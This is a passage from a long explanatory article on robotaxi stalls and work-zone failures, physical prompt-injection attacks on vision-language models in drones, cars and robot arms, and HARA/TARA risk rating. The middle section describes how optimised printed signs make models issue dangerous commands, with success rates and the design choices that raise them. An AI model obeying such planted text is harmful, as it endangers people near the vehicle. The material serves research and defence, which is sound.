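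Waiting in the queue for remote staff delays a robotaxi far more than the connection does. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American staff and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines, which is tiny compared with a ten-minute wait. Smith suggests that handling the queue poorly can make delays even longer than the staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff who answered requests in order of arrival might help a car that another one was still blocking.

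The protesters and the man in Denver stopped only a few cars at a time, too few to cause disruption on this scale. The power cut triggered requests for help across a large part of the fleet, and because every car ran identical software, the same gap stalled hundreds of them.

Waymo suspended its service during the power cut, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. At the hearing it apologised and described further changes, including more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff.

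Just over six months after the power cut, dozens of Waymo cars stalled again in the traffic that followed the Fourth of July fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. One resident sat in traffic for two hours. The mayor wrote to the state government that robotaxis had become stuck in travel lanes and eventually brought traffic to a standstill. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo. But *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) points out that the streets were congested anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the robotaxis caused. Waymo replied by listing big events it had served successfully, and promised to keep working with the city.

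Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks a company that handles a power cut badly should have to prove it can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the wireless links that remote assistance depends on.

### When a stopped car is dangerous

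An empty robotaxi stopped by a cone on its bonnet in a quiet street at night is mostly a nuisance. None of the reports on the San Francisco protest or the Denver eggings mentions an injury. Whether a stopped car is also a hazard depends on who is inside it, what it blocks and who is behind it.

The clearest evidence of danger is that robotaxis have obstructed emergency services. During the power cut, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that city officials in Austin have said Waymo cars obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026.

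San Francisco's fire chief recorded 66 incidents with robotaxis between May 2022 and July 2023, but this older figure is less useful because it includes cars that drove over hoses or into active fire scenes, not just cars that stopped. The protesters avoided bus stops and junctions, but they couldn't know whether a fire engine would soon need the street.

Passengers are at risk if someone stops the car to attack it. In May 2026 two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. For about 10 minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. The windscreen shattered in front of him. The police classified the attack as malicious mischief. They could not seek a warrant for the car's video unless Waymo, the owner, wanted to press charges.

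*Incident 853* in the AI Incident Database describes an earlier case in which someone blocked a car's sensors during a night ride and support staff advised the two passengers to stay inside. That may have been the safest advice, but it left them waiting for the person outside to lose interest. A taxi driver under attack might edge past an assailant or reverse away, but a robotaxi that must never risk touching a pedestrian can't easily do the same, so an attacker can trap it just by standing close.

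There is less evidence about rear-end collisions. On 27 August 2026 a driver in Denver hit a stopped vehicle and pushed it into the back of an empty Waymo, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Nobody was seriously injured, and the police cited the driver for following too closely. Waymo said its car was giving way to a pedestrian. A human taxi driver would have stopped too, so the crash is little evidence about the effects of needless stops. Maxwell describes a more relevant lawsuit, in which a cyclist alleges that she suffered brain and spinal injuries after colliding with Waymo cars that were blocking a bike lane. A court has yet to establish the facts.

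Car safety standards distinguish misuse from abuse. A manufacturer might classify putting a cone on a car's bonnet as abuse, but an ambulance crew stuck behind the stopped car faces the same delay under either classification.

### Cars that drove past real cones

A company could make its robotaxis harder to trap by making them more likely to drive past cones. But they might also drive past the cones that protect road workers, which some Waymo cars have already done.

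Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that closed a lane, The Washington Times (2026) reports. There were no injuries or collisions, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

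The experience could still be alarming. *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026) quotes an interview with Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 that month. He said it went through the cones in a construction zone "and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car began to chase it.

Waymo stopped using motorways in May and decided on 8 June to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles. It began installing an update on 16 June and returned to motorways from 25 June, according to its report to the American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). But by early December, InsideEVs was reporting that Waymo had taken its robotaxis off all US highways after a ban in California.

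Waymo's recall filing gives two causes: the software failed to recognise some construction zones, and it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. This does not show that Waymo had relaxed its rules in response to pranksters, but the second cause shows how a competing rule can override a rule about cones. If programmers give cones less weight so that a prank can't hold the car, the car will more often enter a closed lane for some other reason.

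Ordinary streets present the same difficulty. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* reports that a Waymo drove through the Denver market on 20 September 2026 while vendors were setting up. The organisers said it had driven around the barricades, but a local broadcaster reported that someone had moved them aside for vendors and that the car had followed a vendor's vehicle past a "Road Closed" sign. If the second account is right, the car treated an incomplete barrier as passable and followed the vehicle ahead, which is what a company might want a car to do so that pranksters could not trap it.

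In the calculation with p, H and S, raising the threshold reduces needless stops but makes cars drive into real danger more often. Better information can reduce both errors because it improves the estimate of p without changing the threshold. Waymo's update after the power cut, for example, gives cars information about outages across a district, so they have less need to request guidance about each dark traffic light. Lists of planned roadworks could similarly help with cones, but they would not include the cones that police officers and fire crews put out without notice, and those are the cones a car most needs to obey.

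Remote assistants can also supply the missing information. A person who looks at the camera image should be able to tell within seconds that a cone on the bonnet doesn't mark roadworks, though someone from the company or a passer-by still has to lift it off. The assistants' advice is not always right. In an earlier case in Arizona, a Waymo stopped at the entrance to a street lined with cones, and the company told CNN that an employee had given the car "improper" guidance, as ABC17 News reported.

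## Written signs that give orders to machines guided by language models

A remote assistant can interpret an odd scene for a driverless car, but the car has to wait for the answer. To make such judgements for cars, drones and robots, engineers are also experimenting with vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. Because these models can read, a person can try to give them orders with a printed sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"). Their signs made a model output a command for a small robotic car to drive at an obstacle that the model had correctly identified.

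### How a picture becomes a command

A vision-language model is a language model of the kind behind chatbots, with an added part that converts an image into the same sort of numbers that the language model uses for words. The model processes both together and produces text. In simplified form,

command = f(instructions, image),

where the instructions come from the manufacturer or operator and the image comes from the camera. The command may be a single word such as "brake", which conventional software then carries out.

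Language models appeal to engineers who build autonomous machines because no one can collect training examples of every rare situation. A model with broad general knowledge may cope with a scene that nobody anticipated.

How much authority the model has depends on the design. In DriveLM, a research program for driving, the model receives pictures from six cameras and answers a series of questions about the scene, ending with what the car should do. A drone that has to land in an emergency can use the model to judge which of two rooftops is safer. In CloudTrack, a drone system for finding vehicles, a separate detector picks out the cars and the model only decides which one fits a description. That decision determines which car the drone follows, although the model doesn't steer the drone.

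### Text to read and text to obey

When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a letter, the request sets the task and the letter is only material. An order hidden in the letter is a prompt injection. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) describes such attacks as targeting a trust boundary between the messages that define a task and the documents that supply data.

On a road this boundary is much harder to draw, because a driver is supposed to obey some of the text in view. A "road closed" sign should override an instruction to drive on, but an advertisement with an arrow on it should not. The same words can also be safe or dangerous to follow depending on where they appear. An order to turn right might guide traffic around a roadblock or send it off a cliff. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "trust boundary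 confusion". The model receives legitimate and misleading signs alike as pixels, with nothing to indicate who put them there.

Models do seem to have some tendency to distinguish instructions from information. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repeat-After-Me* that models may get less training in following instructions from images than from typed text, and so may treat words in a picture as information. But this would be a habit learned in training, not a rule the software enforces, and a well-chosen sign can overcome it.

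In these attacks, the model reads the sign correctly, and the weakness lies in what its designers built it to do with the words. In ISO's terms, this looks like an insufficiency of specification, because the designers wanted a machine that responds to signs but did not define which signs it should respond to. They could fix the specification by requiring the machine to obey only legitimate signs. But no current model can reliably tell which signs are legitimate, so the machine would then have a performance insufficiency.

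### The CHAI experiments

Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker can display a sign but can't touch the vehicle or its computers. The attacker knows the vehicle's task and the standing instructions its maker gave the model, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. That is a fairly generous assumption, although the team argues that such instructions often appear in product documentation or leak.

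Signs with a plain order often failed. In two early examples, DriveLM read the sign but still stopped for pedestrians. The team therefore used a second language model to propose short phrases, then used a search program to vary the sign's colours and look for one design that worked in many views. The targets were GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

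An attack succeeded if the model gave the output the attacker wanted. The table shows success rates for pictures that the team had not used to design the signs.

| Task | Attacker's aim | GPT-4o, without and with sign | InternVL, without and with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | Drone chooses the crowded roof | 0%, 71% | 22%, 52% |
| CloudTrack | Drone takes a civilian car for a police car | 0%, 91% | 15%, 67% |
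| DriveLM | Car takes an action the attacker chose | 2%, 82% | 33%, 51% |

The results are clear for GPT-4o but less so for InternVL, because it made many of the same mistakes with no sign present. In the driving task, InternVL's mistake rate was only 18 percentage points higher with the sign than without it, and each rate has an uncertainty of about 15 points, so this is weak evidence that the sign had any effect.

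Burbano and colleagues compared their method, CHAI, with SceneTAP, an earlier method that also puts misleading text into a scene but designs it for one particular picture. On the pictures used to design the signs, SceneTAP redirected GPT-4o's landing decision in 6% of cases and CHAI in 73%. In CloudTrack the gap was much smaller, with SceneTAP succeeding in 77% of cases and CHAI in 92%. The team also tried a conventional adversarial patch, a coloured pattern without words, on the landing task. It worked in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image and in 40% when it covered 64%, which would be impractically large on a real rooftop. The patch test used a third model, so the comparison is rough.

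The choice of words mattered more than the look of the sign. In attacks on GPT-4o's landing decision, poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 26%, and well-chosen words in optimised colours 73%. Designing a sign for a single view raised success to 84% in that view, but such signs succeeded only 48% of the time in new views, so an attacker who doesn't know exactly where the drone will be does better with a general design. Simulated rain made no difference to the landing attack on GPT-4o but reduced the CloudTrack attack's success rate from 91% to 80%. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in examples, and passers-by may not understand them well enough to report them.

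Most of these tests used still pictures, just over a hundred in all. The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, in which the model's choice determined where the drone went. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs with a sign.

For the physical test, the researchers parked one small robotic car in front of another and printed their signs on paper. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car behind to go forward in 4% of cases. The rate rose to 88% with a sign on the parked car and to 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the car and to 42% with a sign beside it. These percentages come from photographs taken with the robot's camera under different lighting and from different positions, so they measure dangerous commands rather than collisions.

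In its written explanations, GPT-4o identified the vehicle in front, read the sign accurately, and stated that moving forward could cause a collision. Its error was to then treat the sign as an indication that moving forward was safe. Few drivers would obey a sign on a visible obstacle if doing so meant hitting it.

### Tests on other models in 2026

Several groups have since tested similar attacks, with very different success rates. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, none of them recent, and assumed the attacker did not know what the user had asked. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, their signs succeeded in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the word the attacker wanted, which is easier to achieve than making a vehicle carry out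 a command.

The signs worked much less well when they looked small. In a simulated city, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 13% of the image, but only 8% of the time when it filled 3%. Doubling the distance to an object cuts its area in the image to about a quarter, which would be enough to account for that difference in size. An attacker who wanted to influence a fast car from far away would therefore need a very large sign.

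Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) found lower success rates in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, with one of 20 unoptimised printed notes in view, and asked three models to plan the arm's next move. Notes that claimed official authority worked most often, and notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked. A harmless greeting had no effect.

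The researchers also checked whether each model mentioned the note when it explained its plan. Nearly every successful attack, 99.9% of them, left such a mention. The success rate is therefore roughly the chance that the model mentions the note times the chance that it then obeys:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it, if mentioned | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
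| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Qwen was safer on both counts. GPT-4o mentioned the notes less often than Gemini but was more likely to follow them when it did. Clearer orders from the operator didn't help either. When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, Gemini's overall rate rose from 21% to 41%, apparently because a note could then replace that rule with another.

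Chang and colleagues tested seven models on image editing and household robot tasks, including a newer one, GPT-5. Without any added defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text in their main comparison. But it also followed only 3.7% of the helpful text, such as warnings, although it could read the words. A car that responded to text this way would be hard to hijack, but it would also drive past a "road closed" sign, as an unprotected model did in one of the team's driving examples.

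Chen and colleagues attacked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent models in these studies, through images in ordinary computer tasks. Earlier methods of writing instructions into an image succeeded at most 18% of the time, while an attack the researchers refined over repeated attempts succeeded at least 47% of the time. Newer models therefore seem to resist a plain written order fairly well, but not a persistent attacker.

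It is unclear what this means for vehicles. Chen's team needed the model to produce an exact computer command, in which one wrong character can ruin the attack. A driving model that chooses between "stop", "go" and a few other actions may be easier to manipulate. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, is consistent with this, as its attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give guidance, for instance about which way to walk. None of these teams repeated the CHAI driving tests on models as new as GPT-5.5.

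### Separating instructions from observations

The surest defence is to hide all text from the model. When Samarakoon and colleagues used software to find and blank out the writing in each picture, no attack succeeded on any model. Telling the model to ignore written instructions in the scene reduced the attacks' success rate to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Having the same model check the picture and the plan afresh, to see whether the plan followed the operator's command, reduced the rate to 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o. None of these defences harmed the sorting, which required no reading, but the researchers warn that they could harm tasks that do, such as warehouse work or handling labelled medicines. The researchers did not test the defences against optimised notes.

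A road vehicle needs to read signs, so blanking out text would replace one hazard with another. Chang and colleagues found a similar problem in image-editing tests with GPT-4o, where a filter that treated all embedded instructions as attacks blocked every useful instruction along with every misleading one.

The paper's defence has three steps. The model first lists all the text and symbols in the picture without acting on them. In a separate call, it then judges whether each is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the machine. It plans only after making these judgements. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97% of the helpful text and still none of the misleading text. GPT-4o's rate rose from 65% to 99% for helpful text and fell from 8% to 0.7% for misleading text. One of the smaller models, DeepSeek, still followed only 38% of the helpful text.

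The team also replicated the CHAI landing attack on a Qwen model. The unprotected model chose the occupied roof, while the protected one compared the sign with the people visible beside it and landed elsewhere. GPT-4o did not make that comparison with the robotic car. The landing test and the team's driving tests were single demonstrations, so the high percentages from image editing and household tasks may not carry over to traffic.

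Three calls to a model also take longer than one, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in each extra second. The defence also creates a new weakness. The first step transcribes the sign, so the second step receives the attacker's words as typed text, which models are more likely to follow. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that one type of misleading message remained a threat for this reason.

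Proof of origin helps with satellite signals but is of little use for written signs. Burbano and colleagues note that a household device could accept orders only from family members, but a vehicle on a public street has to respond to strangers. A worker directing traffic around a burst pipe, for example, has no digital signature to show the vehicle.

### How much this matters for vehicles on the road

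Neither Burbano's team nor Chang's tested a production vehicle. Ling and colleagues write that the need to react in real time currently limits the use of these models in safety-critical driving control, and that developers mostly use them to describe and interpret road scenes. They are describing the field in general, so judging whether a particular car is exposed would require its maker to disclose whether such a model can change the car's speed or route, and what other software can overrule the model. Drones may be closer to the experimental conditions, since Burbano and colleagues say that several commercial drone controllers already accept general-purpose models like those they tested.

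The checks between the model and the controls matter as much as the model. A car with separate obstacle detection, based on lidar or radar, could brake for a parked vehicle even if the language model's command was to drive forward. Such a check would probably have prevented a collision in the CHAI robot test. It would not block a command to stop on an empty road or turn into the wrong street, because neither command puts an obstacle in the car's path. It also would not detect that a drone was following the wrong car.

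Burbano and colleagues conclude that a machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and its mission. A cruder rule, that written text may make the vehicle more cautious but never less, would be easier to test. Under this rule, a sign could not send a car towards pedestrians, but an attacker could still stop the car with a sheet of paper, as they could with a traffic cone. The car also would not follow a road worker's written instruction to pass a stuck red light.

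## Rating one weakness as an accident and as an attack

A neural network might cause a crash by overlooking a vehicle with an odd pattern, whether the pattern is there by chance or someone designed it to deceive the network. Car makers rate malfunctions with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, and attacks with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies both methods to the weaknesses of neural networks in a single workflow. Neither method has a good way to rate a rare situation that someone can create at will.

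### Severity, exposure and controllability

In HARA, engineers combine a hazard with a driving situation to define a hazardous event. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of a car whose lights go out on a winding country road at night. The same failure at noon would be a separate, much less dangerous event. Engineers score each event in three ways.

Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from E0 to E4. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* describes it as how much of its operating life the car spends where the hazard can occur. In the upper part of the scale, each class covers roughly ten times as much driving as the one below. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1 at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, and at C3 fewer than 90% could. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*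 points out that controllability refers to control by the driver, not by the car's electronics, which makes the score awkward to apply to a car without a driver.

The three scores determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D. ISO 26262 gives the grades in a table, but adding the scores produces the same result. A sum (S + E + C) of 10 gives D, the strictest grade, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero for any score, gives only a "quality management" rating. If engineers score the failed lights S3, E3 and C2, the sum is 8 and the grade is ASIL B.

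HARA assumes that the lights have failed and rates how bad that would be, so the probability of the failure is not part of the calculation. The grade then determines how much work the company must do to make the failure unlikely. That work can be extensive. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) derives five safety goals and 73 more detailed requirements for a generic system that keeps a car in its lane.

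### Impact and attack feasibility

TARA starts with assets, the things in a car worth protecting. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives the example of messages that carry braking commands. If an attacker forges them, the car may brake fully at high speed and collide with another vehicle. Engineers rate the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. They derive the safety rating from HARA's severity scale, so the two methods largely agree up to this point.

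The engineers then identify the paths an attacker could take to cause the damage and rate the attack feasibility of each from very low to high. Paths that take less effort get higher ratings. A threat with several paths gets the rating of the easiest one, so a manufacturer does not lower the rated risk by blocking a difficult path if an easy one remains.

Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The software company itemis notes that in the standard's example matrix, feasibility doesn't affect the value if the damage is negligible. For more serious damage, it can change the value a great deal. Abouelnaga and Jakobs rate an attack with false speed-limit messages on the R0 to R7+ scale from EVITA, an earlier research project. For the same harm, the safety risk is R2 if the attacker has to impersonate the authority that sets the limits, and R5 if the attacker can carry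 out the attack through the roadside equipment.

ISO/SAE 21434 specifies what companies should rate but largely leaves the method to them. They may choose their own formula or matrix for the risk value, and the standard allows several ways of rating feasibility.

### Five limits of neural networks in one workflow

Pavlitska and colleagues analyse the software that a car at automation level 3 or above uses to turn camera images into a list of objects, or a labelled map of the scene, for the planning software.

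Their workflow has six steps. The team first defines the system once for both methods. In the second step, they describe what the system is supposed to do for HARA, and list the assets and what could compromise them for TARA. They identify hazards and threats in the third step, rate them in the fourth and fifth, and in the sixth set safety goals and decide how to treat each security risk. They go through these steps for five limits of neural networks listed in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper from Volkswagen and the car supplier Valeo.

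| Limit | Hazard in HARA | Threat in TARA | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: the network copes badly with scenes unlike its training data | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Efficiency: the network needs a lot of computing power | The car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights slow perception down | Medium |
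| Explainability: nobody can follow how the network reaches its result | Failure modes stay hidden during operation | Someone causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
| Plausibility: the network can be confident of something impossible | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Someone adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Robustness: small changes to the input can change the result | A crafted input leads to a crash or a missed object | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |

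A practical advantage of the joint workflow is that the safety and security teams start from one description of the system. If they defined it separately, they might never notice that they were worried about the same network. The table also shows that the two analyses overlap, because the hazard it lists for robustness is a crafted input, which is an attack, even though the method is meant for accidents. Pavlitska and colleagues could have chosen an accidental cause, such as an advertisement on the back of a lorry that happens to confuse the network.

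### The sticker as a hazard and as a threat

The team's example for robustness is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network classify the road as empty, so the car does not detect an impending collision.

| Step | As a hazard | As a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the system | Camera-based perception | The same |
| 2. Function or asset | Interpreting the surroundings accurately | The integrity of the list of objects |
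| 3. Hazard or threat | A misclassification leads to a crash | A sticker hides a vehicle from the network |
| 4–5. Rate it | C3, because a level 4 car has no driver to fall back on; severity and exposure complete the ASIL | High impact, medium feasibility, high risk |
| 6. Respond | Safety goal: perception must withstand manipulated inputs and surroundings | Reduce the risk by training the network on altered images and making it robust to physical changes |

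Running into an undetected vehicle at speed can kill, so S3 is the natural severity score. S3 and C3 add up to 6, which leaves exposure to decide the grade. It is not obvious which situation the exposure score should describe. The scores below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the choice of situation affects the grade.

| Situation | Exposure | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Driving behind another vehicle | E4 | ASIL D |
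| Driving behind a vehicle with an unusual pattern on it | E2 | ASIL B |
| Driving behind a vehicle with a sticker designed to deceive this network | E1 | ASIL A |
| The same, if engineers consider it too improbable to count | E0 | None |

The first row is clearly right for a failed chip. The chip fails regardless of what is on the road, so engineers assume the failure and ask how often the car follows another vehicle. The sticker, however, both causes the error and is part of the traffic scene. An engineer could treat the misclassification like a failed chip and assign ASIL D, or treat the sticker as a rare driving situation and assign no grade.

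Even a grade of ASIL D would address the weakness only indirectly, because many of the measures that come with it are for faults rather than design limits. But the manufacturer can learn from the grade how much depends on the network, which helps in deciding whether to add a second kind of sensor.

The security rating is also open to dispute. Pavlitska and colleagues rate feasibility as medium because the attack requires physical proximity. Feasibility can also be rated by adding up points for the effort an attack takes. The certification company UL Solutions lists the factors as elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and window of opportunity, meaning how easily the attacker gets access. The next table applies EVITA's points, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs give them, to two imagined attackers, one who has to design a sticker for a particular car model and one who copies a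 sticker that already works on that model.

| Factor | Designs a sticker | Copies a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 (up to six months) | 0 (up to a day) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 0 (layman) |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 0 (unlimited access) |
| Equipment | 4 (specialised but obtainable) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 20 | 0 |

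A total of 20 puts the first attacker in the second-lowest of EVITA's five feasibility classes, and a total of 0 puts the second in the highest. The car is the same in both columns, so its security rating can change as soon as someone publishes a design. This applies only to models on which the design works, and the tests on four production cars suggest there may not be many.

Physical proximity doesn't lower either attacker's score, because both can put the sticker on their own vehicle and drive in front of the target. ISO/SAE 21434 also allows companies to rate feasibility by distance, with remote attacks rated as easier. This makes sense for hacking into cars, since an attacker who can reach one car over the internet can reach thousands from home. But it would give a low rating to a sticker attack that takes a few seconds in a car park.

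Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective. They assigned the levels themselves, without incident data or a panel of other experts, and considered only cameras. Some of their ratings are surprising. For example, they rate feasibility as high for an attacker who slips manipulated images into the training data, because they consider this easy, but only medium for one who uses a sticker. Manipulating the training data may be easy if a manufacturer collects pictures from the public, but is probably much harder if it records its own. The ratings depend on judgments like these, so two teams could follow all six steps correctly and still rank the same five limits differently.

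### Why implausible outputs rank differently

An output is implausible if it violates physics or common sense, as when the network reports a pedestrian floating in mid-air. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that implausible outputs have a relatively low impact on safety but pose a higher security risk. When the error is accidental, the car detects a false obstacle and makes a wrong manoeuvre, which they score C2 because the driver may be able to regain control. In an attack, an object that makes no sense looks convincing enough to mislead the car without triggering its usual safety responses. They rate the feasibility of this attack as low, because monitoring could detect such an object, and the risk as medium.

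The comparison is weaker than it sounds because an ASIL and a TARA risk level have no common unit. Neither method establishes whether ASIL B is more or less serious than a medium security risk. Within TARA, however, implausible outputs still rank below the sticker.

Part of the difference also comes from whether the car has a driver. The score for implausible outputs is based on a driver being able to step in, while the sticker gets C3 because a level 4 car has nobody to do so. Nobody can correct the level 4 car if it swerves to avoid a floating pedestrian either, so that case should also get C3. This raises the sum by one and the ASIL by one grade, unless the sum is still below 7.

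There is still a good argument for the team's conclusion. Accidental errors follow no particular pattern, and a fairly simple check, such as whether a pedestrian is touching the ground, should remove many of them. An attacker can study the checks and create errors that pass them. The ghost vehicle in the lidar attack, for instance, misled the later stages of the software because it moved as a real vehicle would. Plausibility checks are therefore likely to reduce accidents more than attacks, and a manufacturer that tests them only on accidental errors will overestimate how well they work against an attacker.

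### When someone chooses the moment

The difficulty with exposure also affects a more familiar argument, in which a company counts the miles its cars have driven without harm to show that they are safe. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose a certain pattern makes a car brake hard once in every 50 million miles, and one such event in 1,000 injures someone. Chance encounters with the pattern then cause one injury per 50 billion miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 208 million miles a year, so it would have one such injury about every 240 years, and few companies would give the problem high priority.

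Now suppose someone puts the pattern where 200 of the cars pass each day, and every one brakes. One braking event in 1,000 still injures someone, so an injury occurs every five days on average. The rate is about 17,500 times what it was, although the cars are the same and each encounter with the pattern is as dangerous as before.

Splitting the rate into three factors shows where the increase comes from:

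injuries per mile = r × b × h,

where r is the number of such patterns that a car meets per mile, b is the probability that it brakes for one, and h is the probability that the braking injures someone. Driving on public roads measures r × b as a single number. The result can be low because the car copes well with the pattern, which makes b small, or because the pattern is rare, which makes r small. Only a small b helps against an attacker, who sets r directly.

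Part of the mileage argument still holds. The rate of accidental events remains valid for accidents, as long as the software and the roads stay much the same. If the fleet drove 150 million miles without this kind of braking, the company could still say with 95% confidence that it happens by accident less than once in 50 million miles. The value of h is still partly valid, because it depends on how closely other vehicles follow and how quickly their drivers react. But h is an average over all the places where the cars drive, and an attacker can choose a more dangerous place.

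The distance the cars have driven does not show that they are safe in general, and more miles would not change that. The company needs to know b, which it can measure by repeatedly showing the pattern to the car on a test track. If the car brakes on only one pass in ten, the attack causes an injury every 50 days instead of every five. However, a track test can include only patterns that somebody has thought of, while road driving also turns up unexpected ones.

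TARA replaces r, how often the pattern occurs, with the effort someone would need to make it occur. This avoids the mistake of treating a rare pattern as a safe one. But effort does not measure how often anyone will try, and TARA gives no estimate of that.

With the invented figures, a pattern that stays up for one day causes 0.2 injuries on average, as many as chance causes in 48 years, so attacks would injure more people than accidents if someone did this to the fleet more than once in 48 years. A manufacturer could hardly promise that an attack needing only a printed sheet and no expertise will be rarer than that. It might be able to promise this for an attack that takes experts half a year, though a low feasibility rating doesn't measure how determined an attacker is.

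The company's response time also matters much more in an attack than in an accident. By chance, the fleet would brake for this pattern about once every 12 weeks, each time in a different place. An attack causes 200 events a day in one place, which should be easy to notice if the cars report hard braking. If the events are evenly spread through the day, the first ten take a little over an hour. If the company diverts its cars then, the chance that anyone has been injured is about 1%. If it takes the whole day, the chance is 18%. Neither exposure nor attack feasibility accounts for response time.

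### Putting attacks and failures into one calculation

Some researchers want to replace the separate ratings with a single probability. In *Bridging safety and security in complex systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) use attack-fault trees, diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to the failures and attacks that could cause it. In their example, a drone crashes into a person. One branch traces the crash to a damaged rotor, and another traces it to lost control messages, which may be due to a poor connection or to someone flooding the drone's computers with data.

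To combine the branches, the team gives attacks a failure rate, as if they were worn parts. It takes a published estimate p of the probability that someone will exploit a known software flaw, assumes that the probability reaches this value after 30 days, and calculates

λ = −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30 days.

If p is 5%, λ is about 0.0017 per day, or one successful attack every 585 days on average. The software adds this rate to those of the drone's other weaknesses and failures, then calculates the average time until a crash. It can repeat the calculation whenever the drone's software changes or someone discovers a new flaw.

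Such a number, which the joint HARA–TARA workflow cannot produce, makes it much easier to compare two versions of a system. But a constant rate suits a rotor that breaks at random better than an attacker who waits for a crowd to gather below. Pekaric and colleagues write that earlier research has reached no consensus on how to combine random failures with deliberate attacks. They therefore advise against reading the result as a prediction and use it only to see whether a change makes the system better or worse. Six of the seven experts they consulted considered the overall approach relevant, but one doubted whether to rely on calculated figures when many successful attacks go unrecorded.

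The method also depends on public databases of software flaws. A sticker that deceives a neural network doesn't exploit the kind of flaw these databases list, so it has no published probability. An engineer could add the sticker to the tree by hand but would have to guess the probability. Another expert remarked that if a system has no network connection, attackers can get in only through the sensors. Pekaric and colleagues agree that the analysis would then have to concentrate on sensor attacks.

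## Tracing unsafe commands with systems-theoretic analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that engineers want to prevent, whereas HARA starts from a malfunction and TARA from something an attacker might damage. Engineers using STPA work back from those losses to the commands that could cause them, then ask why a machine would give such a command. A failed chip, a misread sign and an attacker can all cause the same command. The method suits accidents in which nothing broke, but it is less clear how well it handles an attacker who adapts to defences.

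### Accidents as a control problem

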